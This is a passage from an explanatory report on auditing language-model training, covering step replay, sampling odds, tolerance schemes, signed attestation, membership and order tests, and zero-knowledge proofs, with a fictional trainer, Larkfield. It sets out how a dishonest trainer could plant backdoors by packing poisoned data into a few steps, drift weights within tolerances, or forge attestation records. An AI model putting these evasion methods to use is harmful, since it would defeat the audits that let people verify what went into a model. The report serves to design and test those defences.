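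Verde uses more hashes per round, because hashes are small and each round adds delay. With 20 hashes per round, finding the step takes four rounds, and each company recomputes less than 6% of the run to supply the hashes. With 100, it takes three rounds and each company recomputes only about 1.1%, but storing the checkpoints for an 8-billion-weight model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

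The referee still doesn't have to run the disputed step. Each company breaks it down into single operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and hashes the inputs and outputs of each. These hashes have to match the Merkle root that the company gave for the step earlier, so it can't change its account halfway through. The referee finds the first operation where the two accounts differ and checks what is different about it:

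- If the companies performed different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the client's description of the model.
- If they used different inputs, the referee asks for a proof that the input came from the agreed starting state or from an earlier operation they agree on.
- If they used the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee recomputes that one operation.

This takes about a hundredth of the computing and memory needed to run the model. But without bitwise reproducibility, two honest companies with different GPUs would end up in a dispute, and the referee would declare at least one of them dishonest. An honest company whose GPU made an undetected error would also lose the dispute.

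The client gets the right result if at least one company is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. If they cheat differently, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong answer. The client must also pay for the job at least twice, which rules this out for the largest runs. But an auditor who has replayed only part of a run could use the same procedure. For a disagreement over the 100 steps between two Open-1B checkpoints, seven halvings would find the step where the results first diverge.

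### Repeating a step and repeating a run

Given the state before a training step, somebody with different hardware can now repeat that step exactly. Open-1B shows that a trainer can make this possible for every step of a real, if small, pretraining run. Repeating the whole run is much harder. Judging by the speed of one machine in the table, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step of Open-1B and about 2.4 years for all of them. Sharing the work among volunteers wouldn't reduce the total machine time.

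Even preparing for replay on any hardware looks too expensive for a model the size of the largest Llama 3. If a 5.2-fold slowdown applied to a \$100 million run, it would cost \$520 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that determinism on fixed hardware would add only between \$1.6 million and \$8.2 million. A large trainer will almost certainly prefer fixed hardware, and this has little disadvantage for an auditor who can rent the same GPUs, at least until those GPUs and their drivers go out of use.

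The trainer can also adopt the parts of Open-1B's design that slow training less. A fixed data order and a fixed order for combining gradients would let an auditor replay a step on a few GPUs instead of a whole cluster. Combining gradients between machines in a fixed order took about 2.6 seconds of Open-1B's 22-second step, and most of the slowdown came from the arithmetic inside each GPU. The replay software would need to do more for larger models, because Open-1B never split a layer's calculations between GPUs. Even then, an auditor could realistically replay only a small share of the steps.

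## Replaying a random sample of training steps

An auditor who replays only 1% of a run's steps still learns something about the other 99%, as long as the trainer couldn't know which steps the auditor would pick. The trainer therefore has to commit to a record of the whole run before the auditor picks, so that every falsely reported step has some chance of being discovered.

### Commit first, choose afterwards

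For Heron-7B, Larkfield's fictional model with its run of 500,000 steps, an audit could go like this:

1. Before the run, Larkfield commits to the data, code, settings and seed, which together determine the batch for every step.
2. During the run, it logs a hash of the state after each step and saves the full state every 100 steps.
3. After the last step, it publishes the Merkle root of the log, and from then on it can't change any entry.
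4. A randomness beacon publishes a new number, which determines the steps to check.
5. For each chosen step, Larkfield hands over the last state it saved before that step and the batches used since. The auditor checks these against the commitments, replays the steps and compares the results with the log.
6. If a result doesn't match, or Larkfield can't produce a state, the audit fails.

If steps 3 and 4 were swapped, Larkfield could train honestly on the chosen training steps and invent the rest. Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *ReplayAudit* (2026) that each saved state also has to include the run's position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule, because otherwise an honest replay may not match the original run.

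A step is false if its logged result doesn't follow from its logged starting state and the declared batch. One false step changes the weights at every later step, but it doesn't make the later steps false, because each is calculated correctly from the altered weights. An auditor who replays only the steps after the false one will find nothing wrong.

### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose the auditor checks each step with probability $p$, independently of the others. A single false step escapes with probability $1-p$, and $k$ false steps all escape with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

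$$P = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

| False steps | Auditor checks 1% of steps | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 250 | 92% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 299 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An auditor who draws a fixed number of different steps does slightly better. For 10 draws from 200 steps, five of them false, Xia and colleagues calculate a 22.83% chance of drawing at least one false step, compared with 22.62% from the formula.

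These odds are good against a trainer who cheats to save money. To avoid a tenth of the computing for Heron-7B, Larkfield would have to fake about 50,000 steps, and 30 random checks would catch at least one with a probability of $1-0.9^{30}$, or 96%. Thirty checks would still be enough if the run were ten times longer. But to have a 95% chance of finding a single false step, the auditor has to check 95% of the run.

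Several auditors can share the work, as Donaghy and colleagues intend for Open-1B, the small model whose steps anyone can replay. They should divide up the steps instead of each choosing at random. If 300 volunteers each picked 1% of the steps independently, they would have a 95% chance of catching a single false step but would do three times the work of the original run in total.

Saving the state only every 100 steps increases the computing needed for an audit. Reaching a randomly chosen step takes about 50 steps of replay on average, so checking 1% of Heron-7B's steps one at a time would take about half as much computing as the run itself. Sampling whole intervals of 100 steps is more efficient, since 50 of the 5,000 intervals contain 1% of the steps and take 1% of the run's computing to replay. But $k$ then stands for the number of intervals that contain a false step, so a trainer who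 puts 300 false steps into three intervals has a 3% chance of being caught instead of 95%.

Xia and colleagues built a working audit and timed it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps, saved the state every five steps, and planted a false loss report, a false report of the size of an update, and a skipped update. They then selected ten steps at random. The audit software accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, which had the false update size. By then it had replayed 34 steps in 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Some of the 34 were repeats, because the software checked each selected step separately.

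The researchers also tried sampling more heavily from steps with unusual losses or update sizes. In a test on a 1.5-billion-weight model, some steps used four times the declared learning rate. For the same 90% chance of picking a false step, the audit took 49% less time when there were five such steps and 67% less when there were ten. It took 38% longer when the false steps were five skipped updates, none of which looked unusual. Even the reductions overstate what a real audit would achieve, because the researchers knew where the false steps were when they set the sample sizes. The trainer also writes the reports that guide the sampling, so it can make a false step look ordinary.

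### Poisoned data packed into a few steps

A trainer who wants to plant a backdoor needs to falsify far fewer steps than one who wants to save money. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They added documents to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

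The documents were scattered at random through the training data. In a run of 500,000 steps, 250 documents would almost all land in different steps. If the trainer had left them out of its declared data, the declaration would be false for nearly 250 steps, and an auditor who checked a random 1% of the steps would catch at least one about 92% of the time.

A dishonest trainer has no reason to scatter the poisoned documents across many steps. Open-1B used 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, or about 1,200 text windows of 4,097 tokens per step. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill only about 100 windows. The trainer could put them all in one step, which would reduce the chance of discovery from 92% to 1%.

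The 250-document result doesn't show that this would work, because a single step updates the weights only once. Souly and colleagues tested denser poisoning, but with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and made 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in each poisoned batch malicious. At higher densities, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. The researchers suspect this is because a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

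That number can be very small. In another test they used batches of 1,024 sequences, all of them poisoned, and the backdoor worked strongly after four batches. This took about 4,000 poisoned samples instead of 250, but a trainer who controls the data can easily write that many. The auditor then has only four false steps to find. Checking 1% of the steps would catch at least one of them 3.9% of the time, and a 95% chance would require checking 53% of the run.

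Later training may weaken such a backdoor. After five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training, the remaining 995 clean steps reduced the attack's success only slowly. The backdoors planted in pretraining didn't survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, but a trainer could plant one during that stage instead.

The attacker in that study can change only the data, whereas a trainer can change anything, including the weights. For example, a trainer could copy the model after step 400,000, train the copy on poisoned text for a thousand steps, and log the result as the outcome of step 400,001. Only one step in the log would be false, so the formula gives an auditor little protection against a trainer who wants to alter the model once, unless the auditor replays most of the run.

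An auditor with access to the saved states can look for such a swap by measuring how far the weights moved in each interval, which requires no replay, and then replaying the intervals with the largest movements. To avoid standing out, the trainer would have to spread the change over more intervals, which increases $k$ and makes random checks more likely to catch it. How much this helps depends on how far a backdoor has to move the weights compared with 100 ordinary steps, which the poisoning experiments didn't measure.

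Replay cannot detect poison in the declared data. If the trainer commits to a dataset that contains the 250 poisoned documents, every step matches what the trainer declared and every check passes. Finding the documents requires searching the data itself. Xia and colleagues put this case out of scope.

### Proof-of-learning and the trouble with tolerances

The idea of checking a model by replaying parts of its training goes back at least to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). The method was meant to let a company whose model had been stolen prove that it had done the training, and to let someone who outsourced training to strangers' computers check the work. The trainer records intermediate weights and the data in each batch. A verifier then picks some pairs of recorded states and recomputes the training between them, giving priority to the largest updates.

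A thief who forges a training record has to invent a plausible path to weights that somebody else trained. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training, so the thief would save nothing. They assumed that the forger doesn't know the random choices made in the original run. Showing that a trainer used only its declared data is a different goal. A trainer lying about its own model knows all of those choices, and may be willing to do as much computation as a full training run to hide what data it used.

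The scheme had to tolerate rounding differences between the record and the replay, and a trainer can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the verifier accepts an interval if the replayed weights are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the recorded ones. The trainer can add a shift of just under $\varepsilon$ to the weights in every interval, always in the same direction. Each replay starts from a recorded state that already contains the earlier shifts, so each interval passes. After 5,000 intervals, the shifts add up to nearly $5{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Rounding errors of size $\varepsilon$ in random directions would add up to only about $\sqrt{5{,}000}\,\varepsilon$, or $71\,\varepsilon$, if they didn't grow during training.

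A smaller tolerance would leave less room for this, but if it is too small, the verifier starts rejecting honest trainers. Longer intervals make this conflict worse because differences between honest runs have more steps to grow. Later research showed how to get past the early checks, and Xia and colleagues cite it as their reason for avoiding tolerances.

They require the replay to match bit for bit. All 2,100 steps that they replayed on models of 7 to 14 billion weights matched when the type of GPU and the software were the same as in the original training. For the 7-billion-weight model, repeatable arithmetic and record-keeping together made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the text passages. That is well above the slowdown Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on H100s, so the slowdown depends on the hardware, the software and the kind of training.

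### OVIG

*OVIG* keeps the tolerance but sets it more carefully. It is meant for a company that pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, and it lets the checkers use different GPUs from the provider's. To set the tolerance, somebody honestly runs a few training intervals on several types of GPU before the job and measures how much the results differ. The experiments used ten types, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

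The checker compares gradients instead of weights. It replays an interval from the provider's recorded starting state to get its own final weights. It then calculates the gradient on the same batch with its own final weights and with the provider's, and measures how far apart the two gradients are for each weight. This can reveal a deviation that operations such as clipping would hide if the checker compared only the weights.

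The checker also sorts the differences by size and compares them with the honest differences at a series of percentiles, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights. The interval fails if the difference at any percentile exceeds its limit. For practical use, the limits are three times the largest honest differences.

To compare this with an older kind of check, the researchers also set a limit on the total distance between the two sets of final weights. Their attacker added a small push toward a chosen wrong answer to each update, as strong as the check would allow. This table shows how often the attack changed the model's answer under the distance check:

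| Model | Check after every step | Every 10 steps | Every 400 steps | Every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classification) | 2% | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (image classification) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With *OVIG*'s check, the attack never succeeded at any of these intervals. Simpler cheating also failed, such as dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, or calculating at a lower precision than agreed.

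These results cover only intervals that a checker replays. In the recommended setup, checkers replay 5% of intervals, so a single tampered interval has a 95% chance of going unchecked. The attack on the models' answers also lasted only 100 steps. On Qwen3-4B, it raised the wrong answer's score by an average of 0.0000034, compared with 0.618 without the check. If that effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, it would reach about 0.034 over a million steps. This is probably too little to change most answers, but the researchers had already picked the answers that were easiest to change, and nobody knows whether the growth would be proportional.

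False alarms were rare for single intervals. Before the researchers tripled the limits, the check rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With the tripled limits, it rejected none when they changed the checker's GPU, but 1.1% when they reused limits from one dataset on another. But an audit opens many intervals, and one rejection fails the whole job. With 25 intervals, a 1.1% rate would fail an honest provider about 24% of the time. The payment rules are based on a rate of 0.5% for the whole audit, so the customer would be wise to set new limits for each dataset.

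The checks reportedly add 14.3% to the computing needed for training, excluding the computing needed to set the limits. This figure is for a modeled run of a million steps that trains only 24.9 million of the weights in Qwen3-4B, with a committee of five checking 5% of the 2,000-step intervals. The long intervals also reduce the provider's storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes. *OVIG* estimates that the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues would take up about 1,149 times as much space.

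The committee decides by majority vote, so most of its members have to be honest. The provider has to show them the data and the saved weights. It also pays a deposit, which it loses if the audit fails. Let $R$ be the provider's fee, $S$ what it saves by cheating, $V$ any further benefit it gets from cheating undetected, $d$ the chance of detection and $f$ the chance that an honest provider fails. Cheating doesn't pay if the deposit $L$ satisfies

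$$L > \frac{S + (1-d)\,V}{d-f} - R.$$

For the modeled run with 5% audits, the required deposit is about \$493, which any provider could afford. But suppose a backdoor in a bank's model is worth \$10 million to the provider, and planting it takes one false interval. Then $d$ is 5%, and with $f$ at 0.5% the deposit would have to be about \$211 million. Deposits can keep a provider from cutting corners, but they are a poor defense against sabotage, especially by someone who doesn't care about the money.

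### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma move the replay to the trainer's own machines. In their system, Training Witnesses, a signing program runs alongside the training job and records every step. As soon as a step finishes, the program randomly decides whether to replay it. Each step has a 1% chance of being chosen, and the trainer can't predict which ones will be. The GPUs repeat a chosen step right away, while the earlier state is still in memory or easy to recover. The verifier later receives a signed chain of records and checks it without repeating any training.

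This avoids storing thousands of full states. Liu and Sharma compare their system with one by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026), which also replays a random sample of steps but has to save full checkpoints. In tests on a 100-million-weight model, Training Witnesses was much faster for the same chance of detection. Liu and Sharma tested Training Witnesses on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. The main reported figure, at most 1.19 times the normal training time, comes from runs on two GPUs, so it doesn't show how the system would perform on a cluster of thousands.

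The replay must run the same code as the original step. PyTorch and JAX, another training framework, can turn a training step into a self-contained program whose only inputs are the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch. The signing program measures the size of this program, signs it and uses it for every replay. Sealing the step this way stops it from reading an undeclared file.

Hashing billions of weights after every step would slow training down, so the system multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns than $\theta$, and hashes the product $\theta Q$, called a "sketch". A change $\delta$ to one row of the weights leaves the sketch unchanged only if $\delta Q = 0$. If $Q$ has $l$ columns, this almost certainly requires changing at least $l+1$ weights in the row, or 21 weights when $Q$ has 20 columns.

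The mathematical guarantee is weak for changes that the sketch misses. A replay compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one weight chosen at random. If a hidden change affects 21 weights in a model of 2 billion, the randomly chosen weight will almost never be one of them. Including the 1% chance that the step is replayed at all, the guaranteed chance of detection is about one in ten billion.

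The experiments are more encouraging, though they tested only one method of attack on one small model. Liu and Sharma gave an attacker full knowledge of $Q$ and let it search for changes to a 100-million-weight model that would affect the model's output but not the sketch. All the changes it found still showed up in the sketch, because computers can't carry out the cancellation exactly.

The system also detected added, removed and substituted training text with near certainty, at levels that Souly and colleagues had found sufficient for a backdoor. In these detection tests, the false data was spread evenly over the run. If an attacker instead poisoned four whole steps, replaying a random 1% of steps would miss all four about 96% of the time.

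The attestation depends on the signing program, which chooses the steps to replay, checks the results and holds the signing keys. This program runs on a computer that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma protect it with obfuscation, which scrambles the program so that the trainer can run it but, they hope, can't understand it, extract its secrets or change it. They describe this as an engineering assumption. A trainer who defeated the obfuscation could sign a record of a run that never happened, and no one could detect the forgery from the record alone.

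Obfuscation may not withstand a company with skilled engineers, months of time and complete control of the machine. The program also has to share a Python environment with the trainer's code, and in Python one piece of software can easily modify another. The system checks for such modifications, but Liu and Sharma call these checks "best-effort". This may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, one of the uses they propose, because few people would spend months faking an entry. The system provides much weaker evidence about a commercial model worth billions of dollars.

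The paper uses obfuscation because it is faster, but it also offers a stronger version in which a cryptographic proof shows that the signing program ran correctly. The trainer could also run the signing program in a confidential virtual machine, and the security of its keys would then depend on the processor instead of on obfuscation. If the trainer is willing to hand over the weights and data, the verifier could do the replays itself, as in *ReplayAudit* and *OVIG*.

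In any of these versions, a trainer could eventually get a clean record if it were allowed to abandon a run whenever the program chose a false step, go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. Liu and Sharma prevent this by treating an abandoned run as a failure. That rule works for a short experiment, but a large run can stop several times a day, so the scheme would need to let the trainer resume after a crash without giving it a second chance at a step that the program had already chosen to replay.

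## Testing the finished weights for traces of the declared data

Replaying a step takes a saved state, the right software and usually the right type of GPU. A verifier without them can still get some evidence from the weights. A language model predicts text from its recent training slightly better than similar text it has never seen, so the declared data should leave a statistical trace. The verifier can look for this trace just by running the model, which takes about a third as much computation per token as training.

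### Comparing checkpoints

The method comes from Choi and colleagues, whose 2023 test uses the checkpoints from a run. The data that the trainer used between two checkpoints is called a segment. The test works like this:

1. The trainer hashes its dataset and derives the random seed from the hashes. The seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the texts, and a validation set that the trainer keeps out of training.
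2. After the run, the verifier picks about 1% of the texts in each segment and measures the model's loss on them at the checkpoints before and after that segment. It does the same for some validation texts.
3. For each text $d$ and checkpoint $W$, the verifier calculates the memorization, which is the average loss on the validation texts minus the loss on $d$:

$$M(d, W) = \overline{L}_{\text{val}}(W) - L(d, W).$$

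4. It then calculates how much memorization jumped over the segment, $\Delta(d) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$. Texts that the model trained on in that segment usually show a larger jump than validation texts.

These jumps put a ceiling on how much declared data the trainer left out. Take the lowest tenth of the jumps among validation texts as a cut-off. Omitted texts should behave like validation texts, so about a tenth of them should fall below it. If a share $f$ of the segment's declared texts falls below a cut-off that catches a share $q$ of validation texts, the omitted share $\kappa$ satisfies

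$$\kappa \le \frac{f}{q}.$$

For example, if 2% of the declared texts fall below the 10% cut-off, the trainer omitted at most about 20%.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. With a 1% sample, the ceiling consistently distinguished honest training from even the 5% omission. A high ceiling doesn't prove that anything is missing, so they use it to choose which segments to replay.

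The ceiling was also tight for Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for one with 70 million. The trace fades late in training, when the learning rate is low, though it stayed clear to the end in the 1-billion-weight model. This suggests the test would work on larger models, but the largest in these experiments had a seventh as many weights as Heron-7B.

A second check tests the declared order of the data. If that order is wrong, a text from the declared segment has an even chance of jumping more than the median training text, and the probability that at least 65 out of 100 do so is about 0.2%. Changing one character of the dataset changes the seed and therefore the whole order, so a match is evidence that the trainer hasn't edited the dataset since the run.

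The checks also expose some forged checkpoints. When the researchers filled a gap in a run with weighted averages of two real checkpoints, the checks found no sign that the averages had been trained on the segments assigned to them.

### Finding the training order in the final weights

The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needs only the final model. Its purpose is to let a developer prove that someone else's model derives from its own. It relies on models retaining later training data better than earlier data. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, early experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods confirmed it.

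The developer draws a random sample of passages from its training data and notes the step $t_i$ at which each passage $x_i$ appeared. It then obtains the probability that the suspect model $\mu$ assigns to each passage, and the probability from an unrelated reference model $\mu_0$, because some passages are easy for any model. The test statistic is the rank correlation

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}\!\left(\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right).$$

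If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model would favor later passages only by chance. The p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation with training order at least as strong as the one observed, is therefore exact, and the developer doesn't need unseen texts for comparison.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a correlation of $\rho$ and $n$ passages, the expected result is roughly $\rho\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from zero. If the correlation is 0.01, 10,000 passages give a result of one standard deviation, which could easily be chance. A million passages give ten standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in $10^{22}$ tries.

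Many of the experiments used Pythia models. Their developers trained some on the Pile, a public dataset, and others on a version with duplicate texts removed, shuffled separately. These are some of the p-values, from samples of 100,000 passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Order of the original Pile | Order of the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | $1.3 \times 10^{-184}$ | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, deduplicated | 0.93 | $7.6 \times 10^{-158}$ |
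| A chat model fine-tuned from the deduplicated 12B | 0.57 | $3.8 \times 10^{-53}$ |
| OLMo 7B, unrelated to either | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Pythia 2.8B, labeled as deduplicated | $1.2 \times 10^{-60}$ | 0.91 |

The last row shows a false claim about training data. Researchers often use this model to study training, and its documentation lists the deduplicated dataset as its training data, but the weights match the data order of the original dataset. The false claim was probably a mistake, but the same test could catch a deliberate one.

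Of 29 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia, 25 gave p-values of at most $10^{-8}$. Twelve OLMo models, tested against the order of their own training data, all gave p-values below $10^{-4}$. Six models unrelated to the Pythia runs all gave p-values above 0.1, as expected.

The test requires the training passages, their order and the model's probabilities for them. A trainer that wants to keep most of its data secret could disclose the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. If an online service returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities by sampling. Sampling one word for each of 3 million passages still gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test on 64 million tokens would cost about \$179 at May 2025 prices for a small OpenAI model.

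A good reference model is harder to find. When one Pythia model was tested on 20 million tokens, the p-value was $8 \times 10^{-20}$ with a reference model trained on nearly the same data in a different order, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 0.21 with no reference. Few commercial models have a reference as similar as the first that outsiders can use.

A match links the model to an order of data, but not necessarily to a particular set of weights. Pythia models of four sizes were trained separately on the original Pile in the same order, and all of them match that order. The test is therefore less conclusive about copying, but it suits a verifier who wants to check a claim about data.

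For a claim about training order, the trainer must have committed to the order before training. Otherwise the trainer could take the finished model, rank any collection of texts by how well the model predicts them, and declare that ranking as the training order. The declared order would then correlate strongly with the model's performance on the texts, even if the model had never been trained on them.

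### Why added data goes unnoticed

Both tests measure the model's loss on the declared texts. If the trainer used those texts in the declared order but also trained on undeclared texts, the declared ones still leave traces in the weights. The verifier can't measure the loss on texts it doesn't know about.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on their own test by adding either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of code from GitHub to a single segment. With a 1% sample, the memorization test showed no difference from honest training. The weights did move unusually far in that segment, and replaying it revealed the addition. But they concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape these checks too, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

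Liu and Sharma also ran the statistical test in their experiments with Training Witnesses. The test didn't reliably detect amounts of undeclared text that their random replays caught with near certainty. Replay has an advantage because undeclared text changes the result of a step whether or not the verifier knows what the text is.

Passing the test is therefore evidence that the run used the declared data, but hardly any evidence that it used no other data, even if the test covers more passages or gives a smaller p-value.

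### Looking for a particular text

A verifier who suspects that the trainer used a particular undeclared book can test how well the model predicts the book's text. The difficulty is estimating how well a model that had never seen the book would predict it.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, compare each suspect document with documents known to be absent from the training data. They cut every document into chunks, score each chunk for signs of memorization, and combine the scores in a way that lets a few strong passages count heavily. If $k$ of $n$ unseen documents score at least as high as the suspect one, its p-value is

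$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

With 99 unseen documents, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. When a whole collection is tested, a standard correction limits the expected share of false accusations on the final list.

These guarantees hold only if a suspect document that the trainer never used would be statistically interchangeable with the comparison documents. Niu and colleagues prove that a mismatch of size $\delta$ can raise the error rate by up to $\delta$, which an auditor usually doesn't know. One of their case studies compares books from 2021 or earlier with books from 2023, and a model might well predict the older books better because its training data included reviews and quotations of them. The auditor must also already know whether some documents were used in training, which may require the developer's help.

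The wrong comparison group can produce many false positives. When Majhi and Bagchi (2026) tested image generators in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, comparing each image with random ones led to 596 false discoveries among 2,365 control images. They conclude that such tests are exact only if the held-out images are a random split of the same pool. Choi and colleagues meet this condition by using the seed to choose the validation set, but an outsider studying a finished commercial model usually can't meet it.

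Duplicate texts cause a different kind of error. Suppose 200 websites carry the same news agency story and the trainer copied it from one of them. A test will probably flag the other 199 copies too, and any of those sites could wrongly accuse the trainer of using its copy. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag unseen samples that resemble training samples. In a dispute, the trainer might produce a plausible training log that omits the contested item, as Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) did for small image models in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*

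Overlapping datasets can also make unrelated models look related. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an earlier test, which compares models' answers, to two Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, trained separately, one on the original Pile and the other on the deduplicated version. The two agreed on 80% of tokens, while one of them agreed with a fine-tuned version of itself on only 77%, so the test wrongly linked the two. The order test avoids this error because the datasets share most of their texts but not their order.

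Duplicates can also distort the checkpoint test. If a text appears in several segments, the model may have already learned it from an earlier one and show only a small further jump, which would make an honest trainer look as if it had skipped the text.

A publisher can avoid the problem of comparison groups by writing 1,000 random sentences, publishing one chosen at random and keeping the rest secret. The published sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most predictable to a model that never saw it. Zhang and colleagues reject ordinary membership tests as proof but accept this kind of evidence. They also accept a model's reproduction of a long passage, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce one by chance.

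### After further training

Fine-tuning weakens the trace of pretraining data but often doesn't erase it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights for traces of the data from its first 70,000 steps. After another 70,000 steps, the p-value was still about $10^{-66}$. An OLMo model kept a detectable trace of its first pass through the data after a further 2.3 trillion tokens. Finding that trace took 256 million tokens of queries, and the p-value was only just below $10^{-4}$.

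Small models lose the trace more easily. All four Pythia fine-tunes with p-values above $10^{-8}$ had 1.4 billion weights. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the original models. Someone could hide a model's origin this way, but the resulting model would perform poorly.

A verifier who only needs to know which model the weights came from can compare the weights directly. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score for this that needs no training data. In the paper's tests, the score distinguished a model's fine-tuned, pruned (with some weights removed) and compressed descendants from independently trained models and from distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs but don't inherit its weights. According to the paper, a matching score doesn't prove provenance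 by itself, and a threshold based on only a few independent models may look more precise than it is.

### When to use these tests

Choi and colleagues' test adds about 1.3% to the run's computing when it uses a 1% sample. Replaying 1% of the steps would take about as much computing, but the statistical test examines every segment, tolerates rounding differences and shows where replay would be most useful. The test suits a trainer that shares its checkpoints but can't reproduce its steps exactly. The order test needs far less computing. Scoring a million passages with a 6.9-billion-weight model takes about 75 minutes on one A100, so a buyer could check the order of Heron-7B's data for a few dollars if Larkfield disclosed part of it and a suitable reference model existed.

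The tests are also useful when the trainer refuses to help. A developer that kept its own training order can check whether a competitor built on its model, and a publisher that planted random sentences can test a model for them. Anyone can check models whose data and order are public. The task is much harder if the tester can't query the model and has only text the model generated. For one Pythia model, the version of the order test that needs no retraining took 1.28 million tokens of output to bring the median p-value below 0.05.

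## Proving training steps without revealing data or weights

An auditor who replays training steps has to see the data and the saved weights, and many trainers would refuse to hand over either. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a calculation on secret numbers is correct without revealing the numbers. Larkfield, the fictional company behind Heron-7B, could in principle use one to prove that its committed dataset and code produced the released weights. The verifier wouldn't have to trust Larkfield's machines or a chipmaker's keys. The main obstacle is that producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

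### How a short proof can cover a long calculation

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. Suppose a prover claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},$$

or $AB=C$ for short. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the verifier can pick a random vector $r$, say $(1,3)$, and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Here $Br=(23,31)$ and $A(Br)=(85,193)$, and $Cr$ is also $(85,193)$. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, $Cr$ would be $(85,196)$. For $n \times n$ matrices this takes about $n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$, and a wrong answer almost never passes if the verifier draws $r$ from a large enough range.

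In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover first commits to the matrices, so it can't adjust them to suit the random choices that follow. Many systems for machine learning then use sumcheck, which reduces a claim about whole matrices to a claim about one randomly weighted sum of each matrix's entries. The prover shows that these sums agree with its commitments and adds randomness to hide the sums. It can derive the random choices by hashing its commitments, so any verifier can check the same proof.

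Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list four properties that such a proof needs: completeness (an honest prover succeeds), soundness (a false claim almost never passes), zero knowledge (the verifier learns only that the claim is true), and succinctness (the proof is short and quick to check). Buyers should be careful with the label "ZK", because people in the cryptocurrency industry often use it for proofs that are merely compact and may not hide anything, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

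### From one step to a whole run

For one training step, the public information is a commitment to the dataset and commitments to the model's state before and after the step. The proof has to establish four things:

1. The batch came from the committed dataset and followed the declared selection rule.
2. The forward pass, which produces the predictions and the loss, is correct.
3. The backward pass, which produces the gradients, is correct. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more here.
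4. The optimizer turned those gradients into the new state.

Akgül and colleagues' Verifiable Fine-Tuning system can select batches with a public rule that anyone can replay or a private one that hides which documents the trainer used. It also keeps counters that let the trainer prove it stayed within agreed quotas.

Matrix checks don't work for functions such as exponentials. Instead, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs. It combines each pair into a single number. If the hidden numbers are $s_i$, the table's entries are $t_j$, and the calculation used entry $t_j$ exactly $m_j$ times, then

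$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta+s_i}=\sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta+t_j}.$$

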